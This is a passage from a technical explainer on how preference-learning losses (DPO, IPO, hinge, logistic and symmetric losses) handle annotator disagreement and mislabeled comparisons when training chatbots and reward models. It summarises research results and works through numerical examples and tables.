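Fisch and colleagues found that DPO's infinite gaps can leave even preferred responses with very low probability. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability freely. The loss is then lowest when every rejected response has a probability of zero, and the preferred ones can have almost any probability. Suppose training makes a preferred response a thousand times less probable and the rejected one a billion times less probable. The odds in favor of the preferred response have risen a millionfold and the loss has fallen, but the chatbot now rarely gives either response. The freed probability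 can go to responses that no annotator saw. A larger β only slows this process.

The hinge loss and IPO stop pushing the two responses apart at a finite gap, but they too depend only on the odds between the responses, so neither prevents both probabilities from falling. Zhao and colleagues' second loss term separately protects against this by keeping the model near its starting point.

Some later remedies use a reward model again. Fisch and colleagues train one on the labels and then train the chatbot so that its log-odds match the reward model's finite gaps, without reinforcement learning. A more cautious version uses several plausible reward models and optimizes for the worst case among them. This did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

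*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't train a reward model. It divides the labels into separate subsets and trains a copy of the chatbot on each. The final chatbot gives a response a high probability only if all the copies do, so one copy's overconfidence about a single label has little effect. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

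### When the scores can be read as probabilities again

A reward model trained on single labels can still learn vote shares if it treats many pairs alike. Suppose a hundred prompts ask for gift advice, each has one label comparing a short answer with a long one, and 70 of the labels favor the short answer. If the model's scores depend only on whether an answer is short or long, it must give all hundred pairs the same score gap. The labels then work like a hundred votes on one pair, and the logistic loss is smallest at a gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that the short answer is preferred.

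A more powerful model could tell the hundred prompts apart and fit every label, and its gaps would grow without limit. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes the two regimes for linear models. If the data are separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction. If conflicting labels give the loss a single finite minimum, gradient descent converges to that minimum, where the scores have their usual interpretation as log-odds.

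Even then, the 70% describes the group of prompts and not necessarily the annotators. Perhaps 70% of people prefer the short answer for each prompt, or perhaps everyone prefers the short answer for 70 of the prompts and the long one for the other 30. With one label per prompt, the labels look the same in both cases, and a model that uses only length can't distinguish them.

Regularization also keeps the gaps finite. Suppose developers add a penalty of 0.175 × d² to the total loss on a single pair. This is equivalent to assuming, before anyone votes, that gaps between responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The best gaps are then as follows:

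| Labels for and against | Best gap, logistic loss | Vote share it implies | Best gap, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 1 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.73 | 67% | 1 |
| 10 to 0 | 2.39 | 92% | 1 |

The logistic loss now gives sensible answers, with a modest preference after one label and a strong one after ten unanimous labels. Soudry and colleagues note that a penalty that doesn't shrink to zero, like this one, generally doesn't produce a max-margin solution. The same penalty leaves the hinge gap at 1 in all three cases. The 70% in the first row comes almost entirely from the strength of the penalty, because a single vote contains so little information. If the penalty doesn't match how strong people's preferences usually are, the implied vote shares will be wrong.

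Early stopping has a similar effect, because the gaps grow gradually and training ends before they become extreme. Their size then depends partly on how long training lasted. Developers can choose the stopping point and the penalty's strength using labels that the model hasn't trained on. One label per pair is enough, because they can check the predictions across many pairs. Among held-out pairs for which the model predicts a 70% chance that one response is preferred, about 70% of the labels should favor that response.

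The best time to stop training depends on how developers intend to use the scores. Developers who want vote shares should stop when the logistic loss on held-out labels is lowest. Soudry and colleagues advise those who care about the ordering to watch the error rate, which may keep falling long after the loss has begun to rise. Barla and colleagues consider the held-out loss an unreliable guide to when to stop DPO training, because it is only loosely related to the quality of the chatbot's responses.

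## How much annotator disagreement is error

A developer who trains one score per response usually ends up treating the minority's labels as errors, whichever loss they use. That does little harm if the three annotators who preferred the long necklace answer clicked the wrong button, but if they wanted more detail, the developer has overruled a preference they would express again if asked. Researchers were studying how often each happens well before anyone trained chatbots on preference labels.

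### Older research on labeling text

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Workers disagreed about this sentence, and careful readers could too, because it only suggests that antibiotics work against the disease.

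The overall distribution of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. Careless errors made at a constant rate would also produce a stable distribution, so the better evidence against carelessness is that disagreement was concentrated in the vague sentences. Disagreement persisted among medical experts, who agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences and had an overall accuracy of 79%, compared with 81% for the crowd. These accuracy figures assume that at least some sentences have a correct answer. Experts tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't state.

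Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, designed a more direct test. They showed people two sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true given the first, on a sliding scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". Fifty people rated each of 500 pairs. The researchers then removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, along with other unusable data, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

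Ratings should form one cluster if people are making random errors around one true answer, and two if people hold two lasting interpretations. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of distribution to some of the ratings for each sentence pair and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a second cluster containing more than a fifth of the weight, and these extra clusters generally reappeared in the held-out ratings. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

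In a further experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when they compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain the higher variance, but fatigue shouldn't split people into two groups, and the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

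Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named this kind of disagreement "human label variation". It is plausible variation between people doing their best, whether because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, or several answers are acceptable. Errors, by contrast, come from things like lapses of attention. The work is a position paper with no new experiments, but it collects earlier findings, including one that training only on high-agreement items can make a model worse. Plank also observes that researchers have largely neglected the problem of distinguishing errors from variation.

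Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and argue that annotation practice still treats disagreement as technical noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that separates an item's difficulty from an annotator's bias and from situational noise. The model allows for either a single shared truth or a different truth for each person, and includes a diagnostic for deciding which better suits a task.

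### Disputed pairs in preference data

The older studies asked what a text means, and that question has a correct answer more often than which response someone prefers. Until recently, public preference datasets had either one annotator per pair or a single label that combined several people's judgments, so outside researchers couldn't examine the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two of these datasets. In MultiPref, the source of the necklace example, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and each person's preference is the difference between their scores for the two responses.

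A pair of responses counts as diverging here if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

These figures are weaker evidence against the idea that disagreement is error than they look, because a modest error rate could produce them. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each of four annotators independently gets it wrong 12% of the time. They would then disagree on about 40% of pairs, close to MultiPref's 39%. An annotator with that error rate would contradict themselves on 21% of repeated questions. The inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite for other language tasks is higher, at around 25%.

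The argument that disagreement is not error therefore depends on what people disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs with diverging preferences in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
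| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity and differing interpretations of the prompt influence over 75% of them. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, as in the necklace example.

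The percentages in each column add up to about 160% because many pairs have several causes. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can usually attribute a disagreement to taste, even if the annotator who dissented was only tired. The samples are also small. Fourteen percent of 50 pairs is seven pairs, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%, and HelpSteer2's 24% could be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The coders agreed only moderately about causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

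The last row, which covers hallucinations and other faults in the chatbot's responses, includes both errors and differences in judgment. An annotator who overlooked a false statement would probably change their label if shown it, so that label is noise, but one who noticed it and still found the response more useful made no mistake. None of the ten causes covers misclicks or annotators who skimmed both answers. The table makes it unlikely that faulty responses explain most disagreements, but it doesn't measure how many come from carelessness.

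### What reward models learn from disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models can tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. They trained Bradley-Terry models, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, either on the majority's choice for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. For about 500 test pairs from each dataset, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the response it favored.

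| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (nobody rejected the majority's choice) | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Tied (most annotators called it a tie) | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Disputed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

Majority labels omit dissent, so the confidence of a model trained on them is expected on disputed pairs. When a model is trained on all labels, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the vote share, so the model should be nearly certain about agreed pairs and much less certain about disputed ones. Training on all labels did lower confidence, but by about the same amount on both kinds of pairs. The model's 66% for disputed MultiPref pairs is reasonable, since a three-to-one split is 75% and an even split is 50%. Its larger mistake is giving only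 67% to pairs on which all annotators agreed.

The model was trained on the right target but failed to predict, from the text of a new pair, whether people would disagree about it. Using a single score per response did not cause this failure, because two scores can match any split on one pair.

The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than a pair without such a dispute. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reward models that learn a distribution of scores for each response scored up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16 on each. On MultiPref, they did so without losing accuracy in predicting which response people preferred.

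Some of this gain probably comes from better data. The improved models were also trained on ties and on how strongly annotators preferred a response, whereas the Bradley-Terry models were trained only on which response won. When Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional model on wins alone, using the loss function from Siththaranjan and colleagues, its AUROC was only 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy on MultiPref fell from 66% to 53%. Even the best models are still far from reliable at identifying examples on which annotators disagree.

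The comparison did not include a hinge-loss model. In theory, there is little reason to expect such a model to separate disputed pairs from agreed ones, because the hinge loss has the same optimal score gap for a narrow majority as for a unanimous vote.

AI judges, which now supply many preference labels, can also hide disagreement. One language model judge named a winner on 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When people disagreed about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaces several human labels with one AI label may therefore lose the evidence that people disagreed.

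### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If some annotators are careless, an obvious remedy is to find out who they are and give their labels less weight. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, add one number per annotator to the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, assumes that annotator k reports the true preference with probability η and the opposite with probability 1 − η. If q is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response is better, the chance that this annotator chooses it is

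η × q + (1 − η) × (1 − q).

With η = 1, this is the ordinary model. With η = 0.5, the result is one half whatever q is, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. With η = 0, the method inverts every label. Christiano and colleagues' constant error rate is the special case where η is 0.95 for every annotator.

Training alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each η. Chen and colleagues also chose which annotator should judge which pair next, and so reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the total labeling cost. They wanted a "gold-standard" ranking, for tasks such as sorting documents by reading difficulty, where it makes sense to call an annotator wrong.

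Crowd-BT can, however, treat differences in taste as errors. Suppose the same ten people judge many pairs like the necklace answers, and seven always choose the short response while three always choose the long one. Crowd-BT initially treats everyone as reliable, so it first estimates that short answers win with a probability of 70%. It then calculates the reliability η that makes each person's labels most probable, which is 1 for the seven and 0 for the three. When it re-estimates the scores, it reverses the three dissenters' labels, so all ten people now count as evidence for the short answer. Apart from a small regularization term, nothing stops the predicted share from rising to 100%. Chen and colleagues describe annotators with an η near zero as malicious or poorly informed.

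The model would fit the labels equally well if the three annotators were right and the seven were malicious, because reversing all the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves each probability unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in a related model. The method's result agrees with the majority only because it initially treats every annotator as reliable.

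In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each annotator's score differences by a positive reliability parameter, like the one Liu and colleagues describe. They prove that this gives more precise scores than treating all annotators alike, provided the model is correct and annotators differ in reliability. Because the parameter can't be negative, a person who always dissents gets a weight near zero, so the method ignores the three people who like long answers instead of reversing their labels. Xie and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a hidden true answer, such as how much work a delivery route takes, and exclude individual preferences.

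Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to chatbots. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie, and estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true preference. They then train with DPO on the inferred preferences, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With equally reliable annotators and the method's scaling coefficient set to 1, a five-to-zero vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote 0.51. A close vote therefore has less influence on the chatbot, but still moves it toward the inferred winner. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and needn't be objectively correct, but when a population is divided, that summary leaves out one side.

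### A method without a noise model

All these methods assume a particular formula for how annotators err. Zhang and Chen (2025) do not assume one in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. Their maximum-score method looks for the ranking that maximizes the number of individual comparisons it agrees with minus the number it contradicts. For pairwise labels, this is the same as minimizing the number of violated constraints, which support vector machines avoid doing because it is NP-hard. Zhang and Chen use an approximate algorithm, which they apply to tennis results and a survey of sushi preferences.

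With enough raters and suitable sampling of the items, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order provably shrinks to zero. The proof requires every rater to lean toward the same global ranking on every pair. Each rater's comparisons then favor the true order on average, so that order has the highest expected total. Raters can differ in how noisy they are and in the form their noise takes. For example, one may favor the better item 51% of the time and another 99%.

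The three people who always prefer long answers violate this assumption, however many labels they give. The method puts the short answer first by seven votes to three. It counts the three votes as votes against the short answer, which is fairer than reversing them, but the resulting ranking doesn't show the split. It also ranks a fixed list of items, so it can't by itself score a chatbot's new responses.

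### Telling a careless annotator from an unusual one

A single reliability number can confuse very different people. Suppose half of the comparisons turn on length and half on accuracy, and the majority clearly prefers short, accurate answers. Here is how Crowd-BT would treat three annotators who often disagree with it:

| Annotator | Agrees with the majority on length | Agrees with the majority on accuracy | Repeats their own answer | Estimated η | Effect on their labels |
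|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | Ignored |
| Mixes up the two buttons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | Reversed |
| Wants long, accurate answers | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | Ignored |

The method handles the first two annotators correctly. But it also discards every label from the third, who never made a mistake, because half of those labels contradict the majority.

Asking some questions twice would distinguish annotators with stable tastes from those who click at random. So would checking whether someone's labels predict their other choices. Bose and colleagues fitted personal weights on the PRISM dataset, and these predicted people's other choices better than a single reward model did. Random clicking can't produce such a gain, so at least some of the disagreement in PRISM reflects stable tastes. Neither check would catch an annotator who consistently misreads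 the instructions.

Aroyo and Welty label a worker low quality only if that person regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. They first remove the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned hard ones. They report that their measures identify low-quality workers with more than 90% effectiveness. Under this rule, the three people who like long answers wouldn't be labeled low quality, because they agree with one another. But the rule would still flag an annotator who was alone in holding a minority view, and it would mistake several annotators who shared a misunderstanding for a real minority.

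Developers could also judge reliability only on comparisons that have a checkable answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, and leave out questions of taste. The third annotator would then be rated fully reliable. Where no experts are available to supply answers, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as settled if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. A 70–30 split over length would never meet that threshold, so it couldn't lower anyone's reliability rating. But if only one person in twenty holds a view, the pair would usually count as settled, and the people who hold that view would lose influence over everything else they label.

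## How each loss copes with wrong labels

The simplest model of mistaken labels, such as misclicks, is random flipping, in which every label has the same probability e of recording the opposite of what the annotator preferred, regardless of the prompt, the responses or the annotator.

If a share p of annotators truly prefer the first response, a label can favor it in two ways. Either the annotator prefers it and no flip occurs, or the annotator prefers the other one and a flip does. The recorded share is therefore

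(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the true share is 90% and the flip rate is 20%, the recorded share falls to 74%. The best gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05 under the logistic loss and stays at 1 under the hinge loss. Both losses still rank the right response first. They will do so on any single pair as long as the flip rate e is below one half, because the response with the true majority then also has the majority of recorded labels.

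The hinge loss looks more robust here only because the score gap that minimizes it does not depend on the size of the majority. A developer who wants scores that reflect vote shares has to either accept that they change with the label noise or correct for the noise.

Flips also shrink the logistic gaps, proportionally most for near-unanimous judgments, such as those against a dangerous answer. At a flip rate of 20%, no recorded share can exceed 80%, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The gap for a true share of 60% shrinks by about 40% (from 0.41 to 0.24), while the gap for a true share of 99% shrinks by about 70% (from 4.60 to 1.35).

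### When the order changes

A real reward model can't set each gap separately, so random flips can change the order under either loss. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) shows this with three points on a line, and the example can be restated in terms of preferences. Suppose a reward model scores responses by their friendliness and number of facts. In each of three pairs, one response is a point friendlier but has fewer facts. In the first two pairs, it has 5 and 10 fewer, and people prefer it. In the third, it has 11 fewer, and people prefer the other response. Any model that counts a point of friendliness as worth between 10 and 11 facts gets all three pairs right.

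Now collect many labels on each pair and flip 30% of them. The weights that minimize the hinge loss value a point of friendliness at only 8 facts, so the model gets the second pair wrong:

| Facts missing from the friendlier response | Truly preferred response | Its lead after training on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Friendlier | 1 |
| 10 | Friendlier | −0.67 |
| 11 | More factual | 1 |

The logistic loss fails on the same data. Manwani and Sastry fix the weight on facts at 1 in this case and learn only the weight on friendliness. The flipped labels lower that weight from 10.5 to 9.9, which again puts the second pair in the wrong order.

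A little algebra explains why. Let z be the lead of the truly preferred response. After random flips, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − e) loss(z) + e loss(−z) = (1 − 2e) loss(z) + e [loss(z) + loss(−z)].

The first term on the right is the loss without flips, scaled down. The bracket depends only on the size of the lead, not on which response has it. For the hinge loss, the bracket equals 2 for leads of up to 1 and 1 + |z| for larger ones. For the logistic loss, it also grows with |z|. Random flips therefore act like a penalty on large leads, including correct ones. In the example, the two difficult pairs can both have a lead of 1 only if the easy pair has a lead of at least 11. Every flipped label on the easy pair would then add at least 12 to the loss, so the total loss is lower when the model gets the 10-fact pair wrong.

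Long and Servedio proved in 2010, and restate in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), that minimizing certain convex losses on flipped labels can give a linear model that is wrong half the time. For any flip rate between 0 and one half, they construct such a case from data on three points that a linear model could classify perfectly, with a margin, before the flips. The theorem covers every convex loss that has a continuous slope, never increases, is still falling at z = 0 and approaches zero as z grows. This includes the logistic loss but not the hinge loss, whose slope jumps at z = 1, so the evidence here against the hinge loss is Manwani and Sastry's example.

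With linear models, the squared loss copes better with random flips. Manwani and Sastry prove that flipping labels at rate e multiplies all of its best weights by 1 − 2e, which leaves every ordering intact. But this requires the same flip rate everywhere. When they flipped 40% of the labels on 12 of 36 points and none on the rest, the squared loss misclassified four points that it had previously got right.

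They also trained linear classifiers to tell one species of iris from two others and tested them against the correct labels. With 30% of the training labels flipped, average accuracy fell from 98.7% to 83.7% for the hinge loss and from 98.7% to 90.1% for the logistic loss. Accuracy for the squared loss started lower, at 92.7%, and fell to 90.1%. This is one small dataset, and the hinge results varied a good deal between runs, but the hinge loss showed no sign here of the advantage it has on a single pair.

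### The pull of one wrong label

The table shows how strongly a single flipped label pulls on the model under each loss. The reward model orders the pair correctly by a wide margin, so z = −10 for the flipped label, and the pull is the size of the loss's slope there. The table also includes the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), which levels off at 1 when the model strongly disagrees with the label, and the squared error of the predicted probability, (1 − q)², where q = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

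| Loss | Pull at z = −10 | Pull at z = 0 | Pull at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Squared error of the probability | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

A wrong label has almost exactly the same pull under the logistic and hinge losses, the largest that the logistic loss allows. The losses differ in how much the correct labels push back. Suppose everyone prefers the first response in each of 1,000 similar pairs, but 200 of the labels are flipped, and the model has reached a lead of 3. Under the hinge loss, the 800 correct labels have no pull, so all the pull comes from the wrong ones. Under the logistic loss, the wrong labels supply about 83% of it. Under both losses, the wrong labels reduce the lead until their pull balances that of the correct labels.

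Late in hinge training, then, many of the pairs that still affect the model have wrong or disputed labels. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) describes the same weakness in the perceptron, an early linear classifier that changes only when it makes a mistake. Mislabeled examples are hard to fit, so they keep triggering updates. One remedy was to limit how many mistakes any single example could contribute.

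The sigmoid loss limits the influence of wrong labels, because a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on it. But a correct label has just as little effect when the model is badly wrong, so a model that starts with a confident mistake may never unlearn it.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, turn the disappearing pull into a formal requirement. When a tiny share of flipped labels enters the data, the effect of those labels on the best parameters must vanish as the labels become more extreme. They prove that DPO, IPO and three DPO variants designed for noisy data all fail this requirement. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's pull by the model's probability for that label, raised to a power γ. With γ = 1, this is exactly the sigmoid row of the table.

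The last row comes from *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the logistic loss on one label has no upper limit, whereas the squared error of a probability cannot exceed 1. On a single pair, the squared error is also lowest when the predicted share equals the recorded one, so a developer can limit the influence of wrong labels and still use vote shares. However, random flips still move the recorded share from 90% to 74%. Zhou and colleagues prove guarantees for random flips and for a harsher case in which a fraction of the labels comes from an arbitrary distribution.

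### Losses that random flips leave unchanged

The bracket in the earlier equation, loss(z) + loss(−z), was the source of the trouble. If it always equals the same constant K, the average loss after flips becomes

(1 − e) loss(z) + e [K − loss(z)] = (1 − 2e) loss(z) + eK.

Adding this up over all pairs gives the original total, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Neither change affects which scores are best. Ghosh and colleagues proved this result for what are now called symmetric losses. It applies to any kind of model, and the developer doesn't need to know e. The sigmoid loss is symmetric with K = 1, and so is the ramp loss, a hinge loss that stops growing once the model is wrong by a full margin.

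A loss is symmetric if loss(z) = K − loss(−z) for some constant K and every z. If the loss is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so the two sides can be equal only if the loss is a straight line. The logistic loss is curved and the hinge loss has a corner, so neither is symmetric. The straight line 1 − z is symmetric, and is called the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the flat part.

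Long and Servedio show that a loss can tolerate noise in this sense and still produce an inaccurate model. They minimized the unhinged loss on error-free data, with a limit on the size of the weights, and found a case where the resulting linear model is wrong half the time. Flipping labels doesn't make the model any worse, so the loss still counts as noise-tolerant. Increasing the lead on an easy pair lowers the unhinged loss as much as fixing a mistake does, so a few pairs with large differences can outweigh many pairs with small ones.

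The sigmoid and ramp losses avoid that flaw by leveling off, but they are not convex, so training can settle on scores that aren't the best available. They also discard the vote share. On a single pair, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite score gap whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

The guarantee weakens if some pairs have more errors than others. Each pair is then weighted by 1 − 2e, where e is its own flip rate, so pairs with many errors count for less. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best scores still don't change if they bring the loss on the correct labels to zero. If the lowest achievable loss on the correct labels is small but not zero, training on the flipped labels can raise it to at most that minimum divided by 1 − 2e, with e set to the highest flip rate of any pair. If the highest rate is 40%, the loss can be at most five times the minimum.

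### One-sided errors and the SymPO experiments

Some labeling errors mostly favor one side. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers responses from GPT-4 to those from an older model, regardless of quality. Suppose developers always list the stronger model's response first, and it is better in 80% of pairs. The annotator labels those pairs correctly but wrongly chooses the stronger model in half of the others. As a result, 10% of all labels are wrong, and every error favors the response listed first.

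Nishimori and colleagues prove that this case reduces to random flips at a rate of 10%. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, so z stays the same. Developers could therefore shuffle every pair without changing the loss, and the errors would then favor neither position.

Shuffling hides the position but not the writing style, and all the wrong labels still fall on pairs where the weaker model did better. Half of the labels on those pairs are wrong, so 1 − 2e is zero there and a model trained with a symmetric loss learns nothing from them. A reward model that favored the stronger model's style would fit the labels as well as one that had learned the true order. The reduction is therefore safe only if the pairs with errors look like the others. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes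 errors don't depend on content, and that in practice annotators probably make more mistakes when the two responses are similar.

Their method, symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), puts DPO's expression for z into a symmetric loss. They first tested the losses on reward models that compared two images of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. The models trained on 10,000 pairs, and the table gives the share of test pairs they ordered correctly.

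| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The hinge loss did no better than the logistic loss. Both models trained for a hundred passes over the data, which may have been enough to memorize wrong labels. Accuracy fell much less with the ramp and sigmoid losses. With the unhinged loss, accuracy was steady but low from the start.

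The results for chatbots were less dramatic. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets, and an AI judge compared its responses with reference answers. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the sigmoid version won 63.3% of comparisons and DPO won 60.3%. With 40% of labels flipped, they won 60.7% and 55.5%. The flips therefore lowered the sigmoid version's win rate by 2.6 points and DPO's by 4.8. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH), the flips lowered them by 3.7 and 4.9 points. Resistance to the added flips accounts for only one or two points of the sigmoid version's lead. The rest may come from errors already in the datasets or from something unrelated to noise. The chatbot test didn't include the hinge loss.

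### Correcting the logistic loss

Developers who want to keep the logistic loss can build the flip rate into it. The most common way is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain:

(1 − e) loss(z) + e loss(−z).

When applied to DPO, this is called conservative DPO. It solves the earlier problem of a single label pushing the gap toward infinity. With e = 0.2, the loss for one label is lowest at a gap of 1.39.

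However, label smoothing adds to the error from flipped labels instead of correcting it. Its formula is the same as the average loss after random flips, so smoothing in effect flips the labels a second time. In the opening example, flips lowered the share from 90% to 74%, and smoothing with e = 0.2 lowers it again to 64%. The best gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the correct value of 2.20.

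Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the effect instead. They adapt a method that Natarajan and others published in 2013 for classification, and use the loss

[(1 − e) loss(z) − e loss(−z)] / (1 − 2e).

The corrected loss works because its average over the flips equals the loss on the correct label. With probability 1 − e the label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − e) loss(z) − e loss(−z). With probability e the label is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − e) loss(−z) − e loss(z). In the average, the loss(−z) terms cancel and (1 − 2e) loss(z) remains. Dividing by 1 − 2e leaves loss(z). In the example, the best gap returns to 2.20.

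This robust DPO increases the pull of an individual wrong label. With e = 0.2, a flipped label at z = −10 has a pull of 1.33, a third more than under the plain logistic loss. But a correct label at z = 10 keeps a pull of 0.33, where the plain loss would leave almost none. Since there are four correct labels for every wrong one, their combined pull balances that of the wrong label. The correction therefore needs many labels that inform the same scores. If a flexible model can fit each label separately, training still drives the score gap for a wrong label toward infinity.

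Christiano and colleagues offer a third option, a constant error rate that builds the flips into the predicted probability. In the example, a prediction of 90% before flips becomes 74% after them, which matches the recorded rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss, averaged over flips, differs from the loss on correct labels. On a single pair, though, the loss is still lowest at the correct probability.

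Noise still does some harm after the correction. For a simplified class of language models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of robust DPO is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of labels, and e the flip rate. To keep the guarantee it would have with no flipped labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

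The developer also needs to know e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice. The developer can't work it out from the recorded share alone, because 74% could come from a 90% majority with 20% flips, a unanimous population with 26% flips, or a 74% majority with none. Guessing too high is dangerous because it can make the best gap infinite. This happens in the example if the developer sets e to 0.3, since the corrected share is then (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4, or 110%.

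Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much robust DPO's correction helps. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO beat both DPO and label smoothing on movie-review text and on HH. Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the true flip rate and found it no better than plain DPO at any noise level. On HH with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO scored 79.7% and plain DPO scored 79.6%.

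### How much noise training can absorb

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer an explanation for why 40% wrong labels did only modest harm to DPO in these experiments. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and the hinge loss when training stops early, as fine-tuning usually does. In their model, prompts fall into two groups with opposite correct answers, and the network represents each group as a cluster of points. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate, e, is nearly one half. If they are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², so going from 10% to 40% flips requires at least 16 times as many.

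In tests with Llama models on statements about AI behavior, accuracy held up much better against wrong labels for "willingness to make acausal trades", which the models represented as two well-separated clusters, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the clusters were closer together. The pattern was similar for all three losses.

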